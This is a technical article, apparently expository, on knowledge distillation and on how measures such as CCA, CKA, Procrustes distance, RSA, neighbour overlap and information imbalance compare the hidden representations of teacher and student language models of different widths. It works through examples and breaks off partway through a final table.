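# Comparing the internal representations of language models of different sizes

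## Distillation and the problem of comparing models of different sizes

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one vector of numbers for each token it has read, called the token's hidden state, which it computes from the hidden states of the layer below. The length of these vectors is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768 and a depth of 12.

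Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a large one. This is called knowledge distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. A student can come close to its teacher's answers with far fewer parameters, but it may not reach them by similar internal steps. Researchers with several students of one teacher may want to know which student's internal steps are most like the teacher's. They can't simply subtract a student's hidden states from the teacher's, because the models differ in width and often in depth.

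### Training a student on the teacher's outputs

The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A network ends by computing one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues' version has a temperature $T$ in it:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

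At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature flattens the distribution. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a teacher that assigns three classes the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 at $T=1$ assigns them 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at $T=3$.

Softening helps because the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information. Given a photograph of a car, a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a much larger one than it assigns to "carrot", and these ratios reflect how the teacher generalises. At $T=1$ such probabilities are too small to affect training much, but raising the temperature increases them and so gives them more influence.

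The student then trains, at the same temperature, to bring its own softened distribution close to the teacher's. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the training inputs $x$, as Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, write it. With $p$ for the teacher's softened probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}\Big]$$

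It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each term is weighted by the teacher's probability, so the student's error on an answer to which the teacher assigns almost no probability adds almost nothing to the total.

In a language model the possible answers are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the loss applies at every position in the text. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of Google models, gives the objective as the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity the student cannot influence. Many recipes also keep the ordinary loss on the true next token. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a study of small language models, uses

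$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $T = 2$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the true-token loss. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients from softened targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$; without it, a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

Distillation worked well in its first tests. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller network trained alone, without regularisation, made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20.

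All of this requires access to the teacher's logits, which many commercial services do not expose. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) distinguishes this soft distillation from hard distillation, in which the student trains on text generated by the teacher. Neither loss includes hidden states. Some methods add terms that do, but basic distillation constrains only the last layer's output.

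### Why matching outputs leaves the inside open

The hidden states of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can change without affecting its outputs. For example, they can all be multiplied by one orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The outputs stay exactly the same if every weight matrix that reads the hidden states is adjusted to undo this transformation and every one that writes to them is adjusted to apply it. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running models at low numerical precision, uses this invariance. The invariance depends on the normalisation steps between layers, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the conditions. If a model uses RMSNorm, some learned scale factors must first be absorbed into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm subtracts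 a mean, which singles out one direction, so a model that uses it must first be rewritten in RMSNorm form. After these changes, the outputs do not determine the meaning of any particular number in a hidden state, such as the 17th.

A rotation preserves which inputs lie close together, but Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that even this can change while the outputs stay the same. They analyse the simplest network with a hidden layer, a two-layer linear one that computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ and has the hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged. But $Q$ can stretch as well as rotate, so the distances between hidden vectors can change. Input directions that the task does not need add further freedom in choosing the weights. Braun and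 colleagues chose weights for which the hidden vectors of a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, while the network still places the items in a hierarchy without error.

They also found that this freedom has limits. The perfect solutions with the smallest weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, and networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have to use representations shaped by the task. Training may therefore narrow the possibilities considerably in practice, but how much it does so in a deep nonlinear transformer has to be tested.

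The last hidden state, just before the logits, is a special case because the outputs constrain it. If two models of equal width give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then their final hidden states agree up to an invertible linear map. Distillation never achieves exact equality, though, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that near-equality does not guarantee such a map. They construct pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their final hidden states stay fixed and no linear map relates them. The construction rearranges the geometry among answers of very low probability, which barely changes the KL divergence.

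A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small mean squared difference between two models' logits guarantees similar final representations. The KL divergence bounds that difference too, but only when multiplied by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a lower bound on all the probabilities that both models assign. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee for language models.

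The same paper shows the failure in trained networks. Its teacher classified synthetic bird images into 33 classes and had also learned to encode an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. Students trained on the KL divergence reached a class accuracy of 0.93, against the teacher's 0.91. A linear classifier predicting the attribute from the final representation scored 0.92 on the teacher but 0.06 on these students, where chance is about 0.03. Students trained to match the logits directly scored 0.72 to 0.75. The teacher and students had the same width, so a lack of room in the student does not explain the loss. The experiment shows that a student can match its teacher's accuracy and keep almost none of a property that is easy to decode from the teacher. However, it used image models and a teacher trained with extra labels, so the figure of 0.06 should not be applied to language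 models.

### Two meanings of "similar"

In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues distinguish functional similarity, which concerns what models output, from representational similarity, which concerns the activations of their layers. Functional similarity is easier to measure because each output value corresponds to the same class or token in both models, so one can compare the values directly. The two usual scores are the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first and the average KL divergence between their predictions.

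If two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Models with the same outputs can still have different representations, as the elephant example shows.

How closely a student matches its teacher is different from how well it performs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues call the match between the student's and teacher's predictions fidelity, and they found it surprisingly low. When they distilled an image classifier into a student with the same architecture, which could in principle have copied it perfectly, the two still disagreed substantially. Students that agreed more with the teacher were also sometimes less accurate on the test set. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found less than 100 per cent agreement in every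 setting it tested. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

Stanton and colleagues warn that better models agree more with each other simply because they are right more often, which matters in any search for the closest student. If three unrelated models have accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent, the weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70 per cent. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student in the same way from an independently trained teacher, and check whether the real student agrees with its own teacher more than the control student does. The same control would make sense for hidden states.

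### What the comparison is for

Knowing which student is internally closest to its teacher would help interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network compute. Haskins and Adams centred their study on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and its student DistilGPT-2 (82 million, with 6 layers instead of 12) partly because extracting a full circuit, the set of components that together perform one task, is more complicated in larger models. Researchers could study a student in place of its teacher, but their findings would apply to the teacher only if the two models' internals matched.

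High agreement between a student and its teacher on a test set may only mean that the test set was easy, as the Klabunde survey points out, and the two models tend to differ more on inputs from outside the training distribution. Haskins and Adams argue that a student which reproduces its teacher's predictions through different mechanisms may be less robust for that reason. This is plausible, but distillation can also help a student generalise far beyond its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from a student's training data, so it could learn about threes only from the teacher's outputs on other digits. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes in the test set.

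The third use is choosing between candidate students, since a developer rarely ends up with only one. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a single teacher, 24 layers deep and 1,024 wide, with five students of the same depth and widths from 128 to 1,024. *ALRA* (2026) pairs a teacher of width 2,048 with one student that is narrower and another that is both narrower and shallower. Different training methods produce still more candidates. When two students have equal accuracy, a developer who cares about either of the purposes above can reasonably choose the one whose internal representations are more like the teacher's.

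### No common axes

Suppose the teacher is 4,096 wide and 32 layers deep, and the student is 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep. Given the same sentence, the teacher's layer 10 produces vectors of 4,096 numbers and the student's layer 10 produces vectors of 1,024, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Appending 3,072 zeros to the student's vectors, or compressing the teacher's to 1,024 numbers, makes the lengths equal but does not align the axes. The fifth number in one model's vectors still has no connection with the fifth number in the other's.

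Another way to handle the difference in width is to learn a map between the two models' spaces. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses such a map to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose width is 896, against the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose width is 1,536. But a map with over a million adjustable entries can create some of the similarity that researchers are trying to measure.

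Differences in depth cause a similar difficulty. Layer 10 is a third of the way up the teacher and nearly two thirds of the way up the student, and there is nothing in either model to indicate which layer of the other performs the corresponding function.

How much the student's space differs from the teacher's depends on how the student was initialized. DistilGPT-2 kept GPT-2's width of 768 and started training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so it inherited the teacher's axes and may have kept some of them. The two students in *ALRA* started from random weights, so they inherited no axes.

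### From a shared dataset to tables of equal size

Because models of different sizes don't share axes, we first compare inputs with each other inside each model, then compare the results across models. Neuroscientists had long done this with brains, which also have no neuron-to-neuron correspondence. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) made it a standard tool for neural networks.

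Researchers give every model the same $n$ inputs, such as 1,000 passages of text. The models have no axes in common, so this shared dataset provides the basis for comparing them.

To compare models, researchers run each one on the same passages and record the hidden states at the chosen layers. They can pair layers by number, pair them by relative position in the stack, or compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. This choice can greatly change the result. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 with its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other. DistilGPT-2's last layer scored 0.314 against the GPT-2 layer with the same number, which is halfway up the teacher's stack, and 0.790 against the teacher's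 last layer. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the student's representations were very different from the teacher's. A comparison should also specify whether "the last layer" means the hidden states before or after the final normalisation that models usually apply before computing logits, since the two sets of vectors differ.

Next, reduce each passage to one vector. A passage of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at every layer. Mean pooling averages them:

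$$x_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} h_{i,t}$$

where $T_i$ is here the number of tokens in passage $i$ and $h_{i,t}$ the hidden state of its $t$-th token. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did this for 1,000 short stories of 64 to 256 tokens. The alternative is to keep only the last token's hidden state. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the only one that can draw on the entire passage, and the model's next prediction depends on it directly. Averaging describes the passage as a whole but dilutes anything that happens at a single position.

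Pooling also helps when comparing models from different families, which often split text into tokens differently. If one model has 200 hidden states for a passage and another has 230, the rows don't correspond. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, used the last token for this reason, arguing that its role in predicting what comes next gives it a similar meaning in every model. When the models split text identically, researchers can skip pooling and treat each token position as a separate input. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) does this to compare a 1.5-billion-parameter student, before distillation, with its six future teachers, using 24,568 token positions from responses to 192 prompts. This gives finer detail, but 128 positions from one response are much less varied than 128 separate texts.

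Stacking the pooled vectors gives each model an embedding matrix, with one row per passage and one column per hidden dimension. The teacher's matrix $X$ is 1,000 by 4,096 and the student's matrix $Y$ is 1,000 by 1,024. Each row represents the same passage in both matrices, but their columns do not correspond.

The last step removes the columns. Within each model, take the dot product of every row with every other row. The results form the Gram matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and both are 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the width of the model. An entry is large when the model gives two passages long vectors that point the same way. A toy case with three inputs and widths of 2 and 3 shows what happens:

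$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad XX^\top=YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The embedding matrices have different shapes and their columns do not match by position, yet the table of dot products between the three inputs is the same for both models. Rotating an embedding matrix $X$ also leaves its table unchanged, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$ for any orthogonal $Q$, so the arbitrary choice of axes in a transformer does not affect the comparison. Stretching the embeddings does change the table. Some researchers fill the table with distances instead of dot products, and similarity measures differ in how they score the agreement between two tables.

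A similarity score describes the models only on the chosen inputs, at the chosen layers and under the chosen pooling. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues measured how much the inputs matter. They compared eleven openly available models of about 7 billion parameters, none of them presented as a distilled student, on commonsense sentences and on programming prompts. The patterns of similarity between models on the two datasets had an average rank correlation of only 0.34. By one measure, GPT-J was much like the other models on the sentences but differed from them on the code. If a developer wants a student to replace its teacher on medical text, these results are a reason to compare the two models on medical text.

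## What the main similarity measures count as the same

A teacher and a student almost never produce identical tables for the same passages, so researchers need a score for how closely the tables agree. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty measures, which differ mostly in the changes they are invariant to. A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation leaves the score the same. For instance, a measure that is invariant to rotation gives a perfect score to a representation and a rotated copy of it. Two models match more easily under a measure that is invariant to more changes, so a match is weaker evidence that they are similar.

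As before, $X$ is the teacher's embedding matrix and $Y$ the student's, each with $n$ rows. Most of the measures first centre the columns by subtracting each column's average over the inputs. This removes any constant vector that a model adds to every input's embedding.

### Canonical correlation and its limit

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions that two models share. A weighted sum of the teacher's columns gives one number per input, and so does a weighted sum of the student's. CCA chooses the two sets of weights, $w$ and $v$, that make these lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

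$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\;Yv)$$

It then repeats the search, requiring each new list to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model, until the narrower model has no directions left. The usual summary is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$ or of their squares. With $p$ for the smaller width, the average of the squares is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p}$$

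where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same spaces as the columns of $X$ and $Y$.

Replacing $X$ with $XA$, for some invertible matrix $A$, changes the columns but not the set of vectors that weighted sums of them can produce. Every $\rho_i$ therefore stays the same, even if $A$ stretches one direction a thousandfold. The argument for ignoring these changes is that the next weight matrix could undo $A$, as in Braun and colleagues' linear network.

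CCA gives equal weight to directions in which the inputs barely differ and those in which they differ a lot, so noise in minor directions can heavily affect the score. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed discarding the minor directions first. Their method keeps just enough principal components, the directions of greatest variance, to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent, and then applies CCA to those. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is unaffected by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift) only if the map does not change which directions are kept, though the 2017 paper presents it as unaffected by any affine map.

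Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated features with variances of 199 and 1. The first accounts for 99.5 per cent of the total variance, so SVCCA keeps it and drops the second. Multiplying the second feature by 1,000, which is an invertible change, raises its variance to a million, so SVCCA keeps only that feature instead. The SVCCA score between the original and the rescaled copy is therefore 0, while plain CCA gives 1. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) accordingly states that, in general, SVCCA is invariant only to rotation and uniform rescaling.

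A more serious problem with plain CCA is that it ignores every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that no such measure can tell full-rank representations apart once their width reaches the number of inputs. Let $X$ and $X'$ be representations of the same $n$ inputs, both of width $p \ge n$ and full rank, meaning that no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Add $p-n$ rows to each matrix, perpendicular to the existing rows, so that the enlarged matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde X'$ are square and invertible. If $A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde X'$, then $\tilde X A = \tilde X'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation give $XA = X'$. Since $A$ is invertible, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps must give $X$ and $X'$ the same score against any third representation.

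The smallest cases show how much this throws away:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0.1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The three inputs are equally far apart in $X$, but the first two nearly coincide in $X'$. The representations $X$ and $X'$ still count as the same because $X'=XA$, where $A=X'$ is invertible.

Language models reach this limit easily. If researchers run 1,000 passages through a teacher of width 4,096, linear combinations of its centred columns can normally produce any list of 1,000 numbers that averages zero. That includes every centred column of every student, so all the canonical correlations equal 1 for any student, and would even for a table of random numbers. Using CCA here would take far more than 4,096 passages, because chance agreement inflates the score even when the passages comfortably outnumber the columns.

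Kornblith and colleagues also argue that a similarity measure should not ignore stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes what a network learns from it. They found that networks trained from different random starting weights have similar large principal components, and a measure that ignores stretching discards this agreement.

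### Rotation and scale: CKA and Procrustes

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores much less. Its linear version treats the two centred Gram matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

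The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The right-hand form gives the same number without building any $n$-by-$n$ table, which saves time when there are more inputs than dimensions.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either model's representation doesn't change linear CKA. Rotation and reflection leave the Gram matrix unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator of CKA by the same factor. Stretching one direction more than another does change linear CKA.

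The link with CCA becomes clear when one splits each representation into principal components. Let $u_i$ be the teacher's $i$-th component, written as a unit-length list of values over the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ the amount of variation along it. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the student. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

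Setting every $\lambda$ and $\mu$ in the numerator of CKA to 1 and replacing the denominator with $p$ gives the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is thus a version of CCA that weights each shared direction by how much of each model's variation lies along it.

CKA gives much more weight to directions with more variance, while mean squared canonical correlation (CCA) weights all directions equally. For example, a teacher and a student might each have one dominant direction with variance 100 and ten minor directions with variance 1 each. If they share only the dominant direction and the rest are unrelated, CKA is 0.999 and the CCA score is 0.09. If they share only the ten minor directions, CKA is 0.001 and the CCA score is 0.91. To judge whether either score is wrong, we would need to know which directions the later layers use.

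*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this objection to CKA. It proves that raw linear CKA is not guaranteed to be near 1 even when two networks represent the same function with the same essential features. Scaling the features unequally or storing one of them several times changes their weight in the comparison. For example, suppose a teacher has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a student has ten copies of the first and one of the second. Both contain the same information, and CCA gives 1, but CKA drops to 0.77. Wider models have more room for such copies, so this could matter when a student is much narrower than its teacher.

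Procrustes distance starts from the embedding matrices themselves. It rotates or reflects one to fit the other as well as possible and measures the mismatch that is left:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\ \lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

Here $Q$ runs over the orthogonal matrices, and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The best $Q$ is $UV^\top$, where $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

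The first form of the formula needs matrices of equal width. One can append columns of zeros to the student's matrix, or use principal components to project the teacher's matrix down to the student's width. The rotation then aligns the axes. The second form gives the same result as padding without requiring it, because extra zero columns leave the nonzero singular values of $X^\top Y$ unchanged.

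Padding and projecting measure different things. After padding, the distance includes any variation in the teacher's representation that the student is too narrow to capture. For a student of width 1,024, the squared distance can't fall below the teacher's variation outside its largest 1,024 principal components. Projection removes that variation before the comparison, so a student can score perfectly while lacking it.

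Procrustes distance is unaffected by rotation and reflection, but it changes with overall scale and, unless researchers centre the columns first, with a constant shift. Dividing each centred matrix by its norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ removes the sensitivity to scale. The resulting similarity, $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$, gives dominant directions less relative weight than CKA does, because it adds singular values where CKA adds their squares. In the example with eleven directions, it is 0.91 when the models share only the dominant one and 0.09 when they share only the ten minor ones. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality. If two students are each within 5 of their teacher, they are within 10 of each other, which is useful when comparing several students of the same teacher.

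### The order of distances and the nearest neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, begins with a table of distances between inputs. Its usual form, as Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, write it, is

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}_{<}(D^X),\ \mathrm{vec}_{<}(D^Y)\big)$$

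where $D^X$ and $D^Y$ are the two distance tables, $\mathrm{vec}_{<}$ lists each pair of inputs once, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation. With 1,000 passages each list has 499,500 entries. Spearman's correlation replaces every distance by its rank, from the closest pair to the farthest, so any change that keeps the order leaves the score alone. One could cube every distance in the student's table without affecting it.

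Whether rotation affects an RSA score depends on the distance used. With Euclidean distance, rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a model's hidden states leaves the score unchanged. But many researchers follow the original neuroscience method and use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' vectors. Computing that correlation involves subtracting from each vector the average of its entries, which depends on the axes. Rotating the hidden states can therefore change the score without changing what the model does. This problem mainly affects models with RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the same average, so with LayerNorm in its original form, the only rotations that preserve the model's behavior also leave correlation distance unchanged.

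Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap drops even more of the table. For each input $i$, find the set $N_k^X(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the teacher and the set $N_k^Y(i)$ in the student, and average the share they have in common:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

The measure ignores the order of the $k$ neighbours, their distances, and everything about the inputs outside the set. Like CKA, it ignores rotation and overall scaling, but it also ignores any rearrangement that keeps each input's neighbours the same, such as moving a tight cluster of passages to the other side of the space. With cosine similarity, a constant shift can change the neighbours, so centring can still affect the score. Some studies divide by the number of distinct inputs across both sets instead of by $k$. This Jaccard version gives lower scores when the sets partly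 overlap, so five shared neighbours out of ten score 0.33 instead of 0.5.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a weak trend towards agreement among the models they compared. Their reason is that CKA compares models on every pair of inputs, including unrelated pairs such as an orange and Bill Gates, where the distance between the two may not matter. They also test a version of CKA that restricts its sum to pairs that are $k$-nearest neighbours in both models. With a small $k$, this score behaves much like neighbour overlap, and as $k$ grows to cover the whole dataset, it becomes ordinary CKA. $k$ therefore sets the scale of the comparison, and a score reported without it is hard to interpret.

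### When one model contains the other

CCA, CKA, Procrustes distance, RSA and neighbour overlap are all symmetric, meaning they give the same score whichever model comes first. A large model might represent every distinction that a small one does, and many more. One could then work out the small model's representation from the large one's, but not the reverse. A symmetric score can't show which model lacks the distinctions, which matters when comparing a teacher model with its student.

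Linear regression is one measure whose score depends on which model predicts the other. It fits each of the teacher's columns as a weighted sum of the student's columns, and the score is the share of the teacher's variance that the fit explains. Swapping the two models gives the score in the other direction. An invertible linear map of the predicting model's representation doesn't change the score, so Kornblith's limit applies to that model. For example, a teacher of width 4,096 predicts any student perfectly on 1,000 passages because it has more columns than there are passages.

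Information imbalance avoids fitting anything. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced it for choosing among features of physical and medical data. For each input $i$, find its single nearest neighbour $j(i)$ in the first representation, and look up how that neighbour ranks by distance from $i$ in the second. With $r^Y$ for the ranks in the student, the imbalance from teacher to student is

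$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^{Y}_{i,\,j(i)}$$

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. The measure is close to 0 if the teacher's nearest neighbours are also the student's, and close to 1 if they have random ranks in the student. A low value means good prediction, so the scale is the reverse of CKA's.

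The imbalance between two representations can differ by direction, as the parabola $y=x^2$ shows. Points that are close in $x$ are also close in $y$, so the imbalance from $x$ to $y$ is low. But $x=2$ and $x=-2$ have the same $y$ and lie far apart in $x$, so neighbours in $y$ often aren't neighbours in $x$, and the imbalance from $y$ to $x$ is high. Glielmo and colleagues use the two values to distinguish four relations. If both are near 0, the representations are equivalent, and if both are near 1, they are independent. If both are similar and in between, each representation has information the other lacks. If the imbalance is low from the first to the second and high in the other direction, the first contains the information in the second.

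Acevedo and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data where they knew which side had lost information. They drew 2,500 random vectors of length 10 and made a degraded copy by applying a linear map that kept between one and ten dimensions and adding noise. The imbalance was clearly lower from the original to the copy than in the other direction. CKA and neighbour overlap tracked the overall loss of agreement but could not show which side had lost information. They then gave English sentences to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and to the much smaller Llama3-8b. DeepSeek-V3's neighbours predicted Llama's better than the reverse. The two models are not teacher and student, so the result shows only that the asymmetry appears between real models of different sizes.

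*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses a related symmetric measure to compare sentences with their paraphrases. It is in effect 1 minus the average of the two imbalances, so it again loses the direction. Even the one-way version can't show why a student falls short, because a student that adds noise to everything its teacher represents may get a similar score to one that has cleanly dropped some distinctions.

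### Nine inputs and two students

Even in a small example, these measures can rank two students differently by closeness to the teacher. Suppose there are nine inputs in three groups of three. The teacher has width 3, and its hidden states all lie along the unit vector $(1/3, 2/3, 2/3)$, so an input at position 3 has the hidden state $(1, 2, 2)$. Students A and B have width 1, so each input's hidden state is a single number, its position.

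| | Inputs 1–3 | Inputs 4–6 | Inputs 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0, 1, 3 | 20, 21, 23 | 40, 41, 43 |
| Student A | 0, 3, 1 | 20, 23, 21 | 40, 43, 41 |
| Student B | 0, 1, 3 | 40, 41, 43 | 20, 21, 23 |

Student A puts each group where the teacher does but swaps two members inside every group. Student B copies each group exactly but swaps the second and third groups.

Each model's vectors lie on one line, so linear CKA is the squared correlation between two models' lists of positions. The teacher and both students use the same nine numbers, so each model's centred positions have a sum of squares of 2,414. The products of the teacher's centred positions with student A's sum to 2,402, and those with student B's sum to 1,214. CKA with the teacher is therefore $(2402/2414)^2 = 0.990$ for A and $(1214/2414)^2 = 0.253$ for B.

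Nearest-neighbour overlap ranks the students in the opposite order. In the teacher, input 1 is closest to input 2, input 2 to input 1, and input 3 to input 2. In student A, inputs 1 and 2 are both closest to input 3, and input 3 is closest to input 1. None of these neighbours matches the teacher's, and the other groups repeat the pattern, so the overlap with $k=1$ is 0. In student B, every input has the same nearest neighbour as in the teacher, so the overlap is 1.

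| Measure | Student A | Student B | Closer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.990 | 0.253 | A |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.990 | 0.253 | A |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | 4.9 | 49.0 | A |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 0.87 | 0.44 | A |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 0 | 1 | B |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Information imbalance (lower is closer) | 0.50 | 0.25 | B |

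CCA agrees with CKA here only because each model uses a single direction, and an invertible map of a line can only multiply it by a number. The information imbalance is the same in both directions for each student, and 0.25 is the lowest value it can take with nine inputs. At $k=2$ the neighbour overlap no longer distinguishes the students, because every input's two nearest neighbours are the other two inputs in its group.

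Four of the measures in the table respond mainly to the large distances between groups, so they are not independent evidence. Student A is therefore not the better match overall just because more measures favor it. If the groups were topics and their members were passages, student A would be the better stand-in for studying how the teacher separates topics, and student B for studying which passages the teacher treats as most alike.

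Wu and Khosla built a similar pair of cases with 20 points in five classes, and compared ordinary RSA with a local version that counts only pairs of near neighbours. When they kept the arrangement inside each class and moved the classes around, the local score was 1.00 for neighbourhoods of up to three points, and ordinary RSA was 0.14. When they kept the classes in place and shuffled the points inside them, the local score was −0.16 with one neighbour, and ordinary RSA was 0.93. Both scores are rank correlations of the same distances, so they differ because they compare the points at different scales, not because they use different kinds of formula.

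### A claim of similarity needs its permitted changes

The claim "student A is more similar to the teacher" is therefore incomplete. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that any claim about a representation has to specify which changes would leave it the same representation. Their main target is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in space, but they extend the argument to comparisons between models. In mathematics, a group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone, such as all the rotations of a space, and the group action is how those changes move the vectors. Yao and colleagues use three nested groups, and sort common measures by the largest group whose changes don't affect the measure.

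| Permitted changes | What they preserve | Measures that ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible linear map, plus a shift | which inputs lie on a common line or plane | CCA |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, shift, one overall scaling | angles and ratios of distances | linear CKA, nearest-neighbour agreement |
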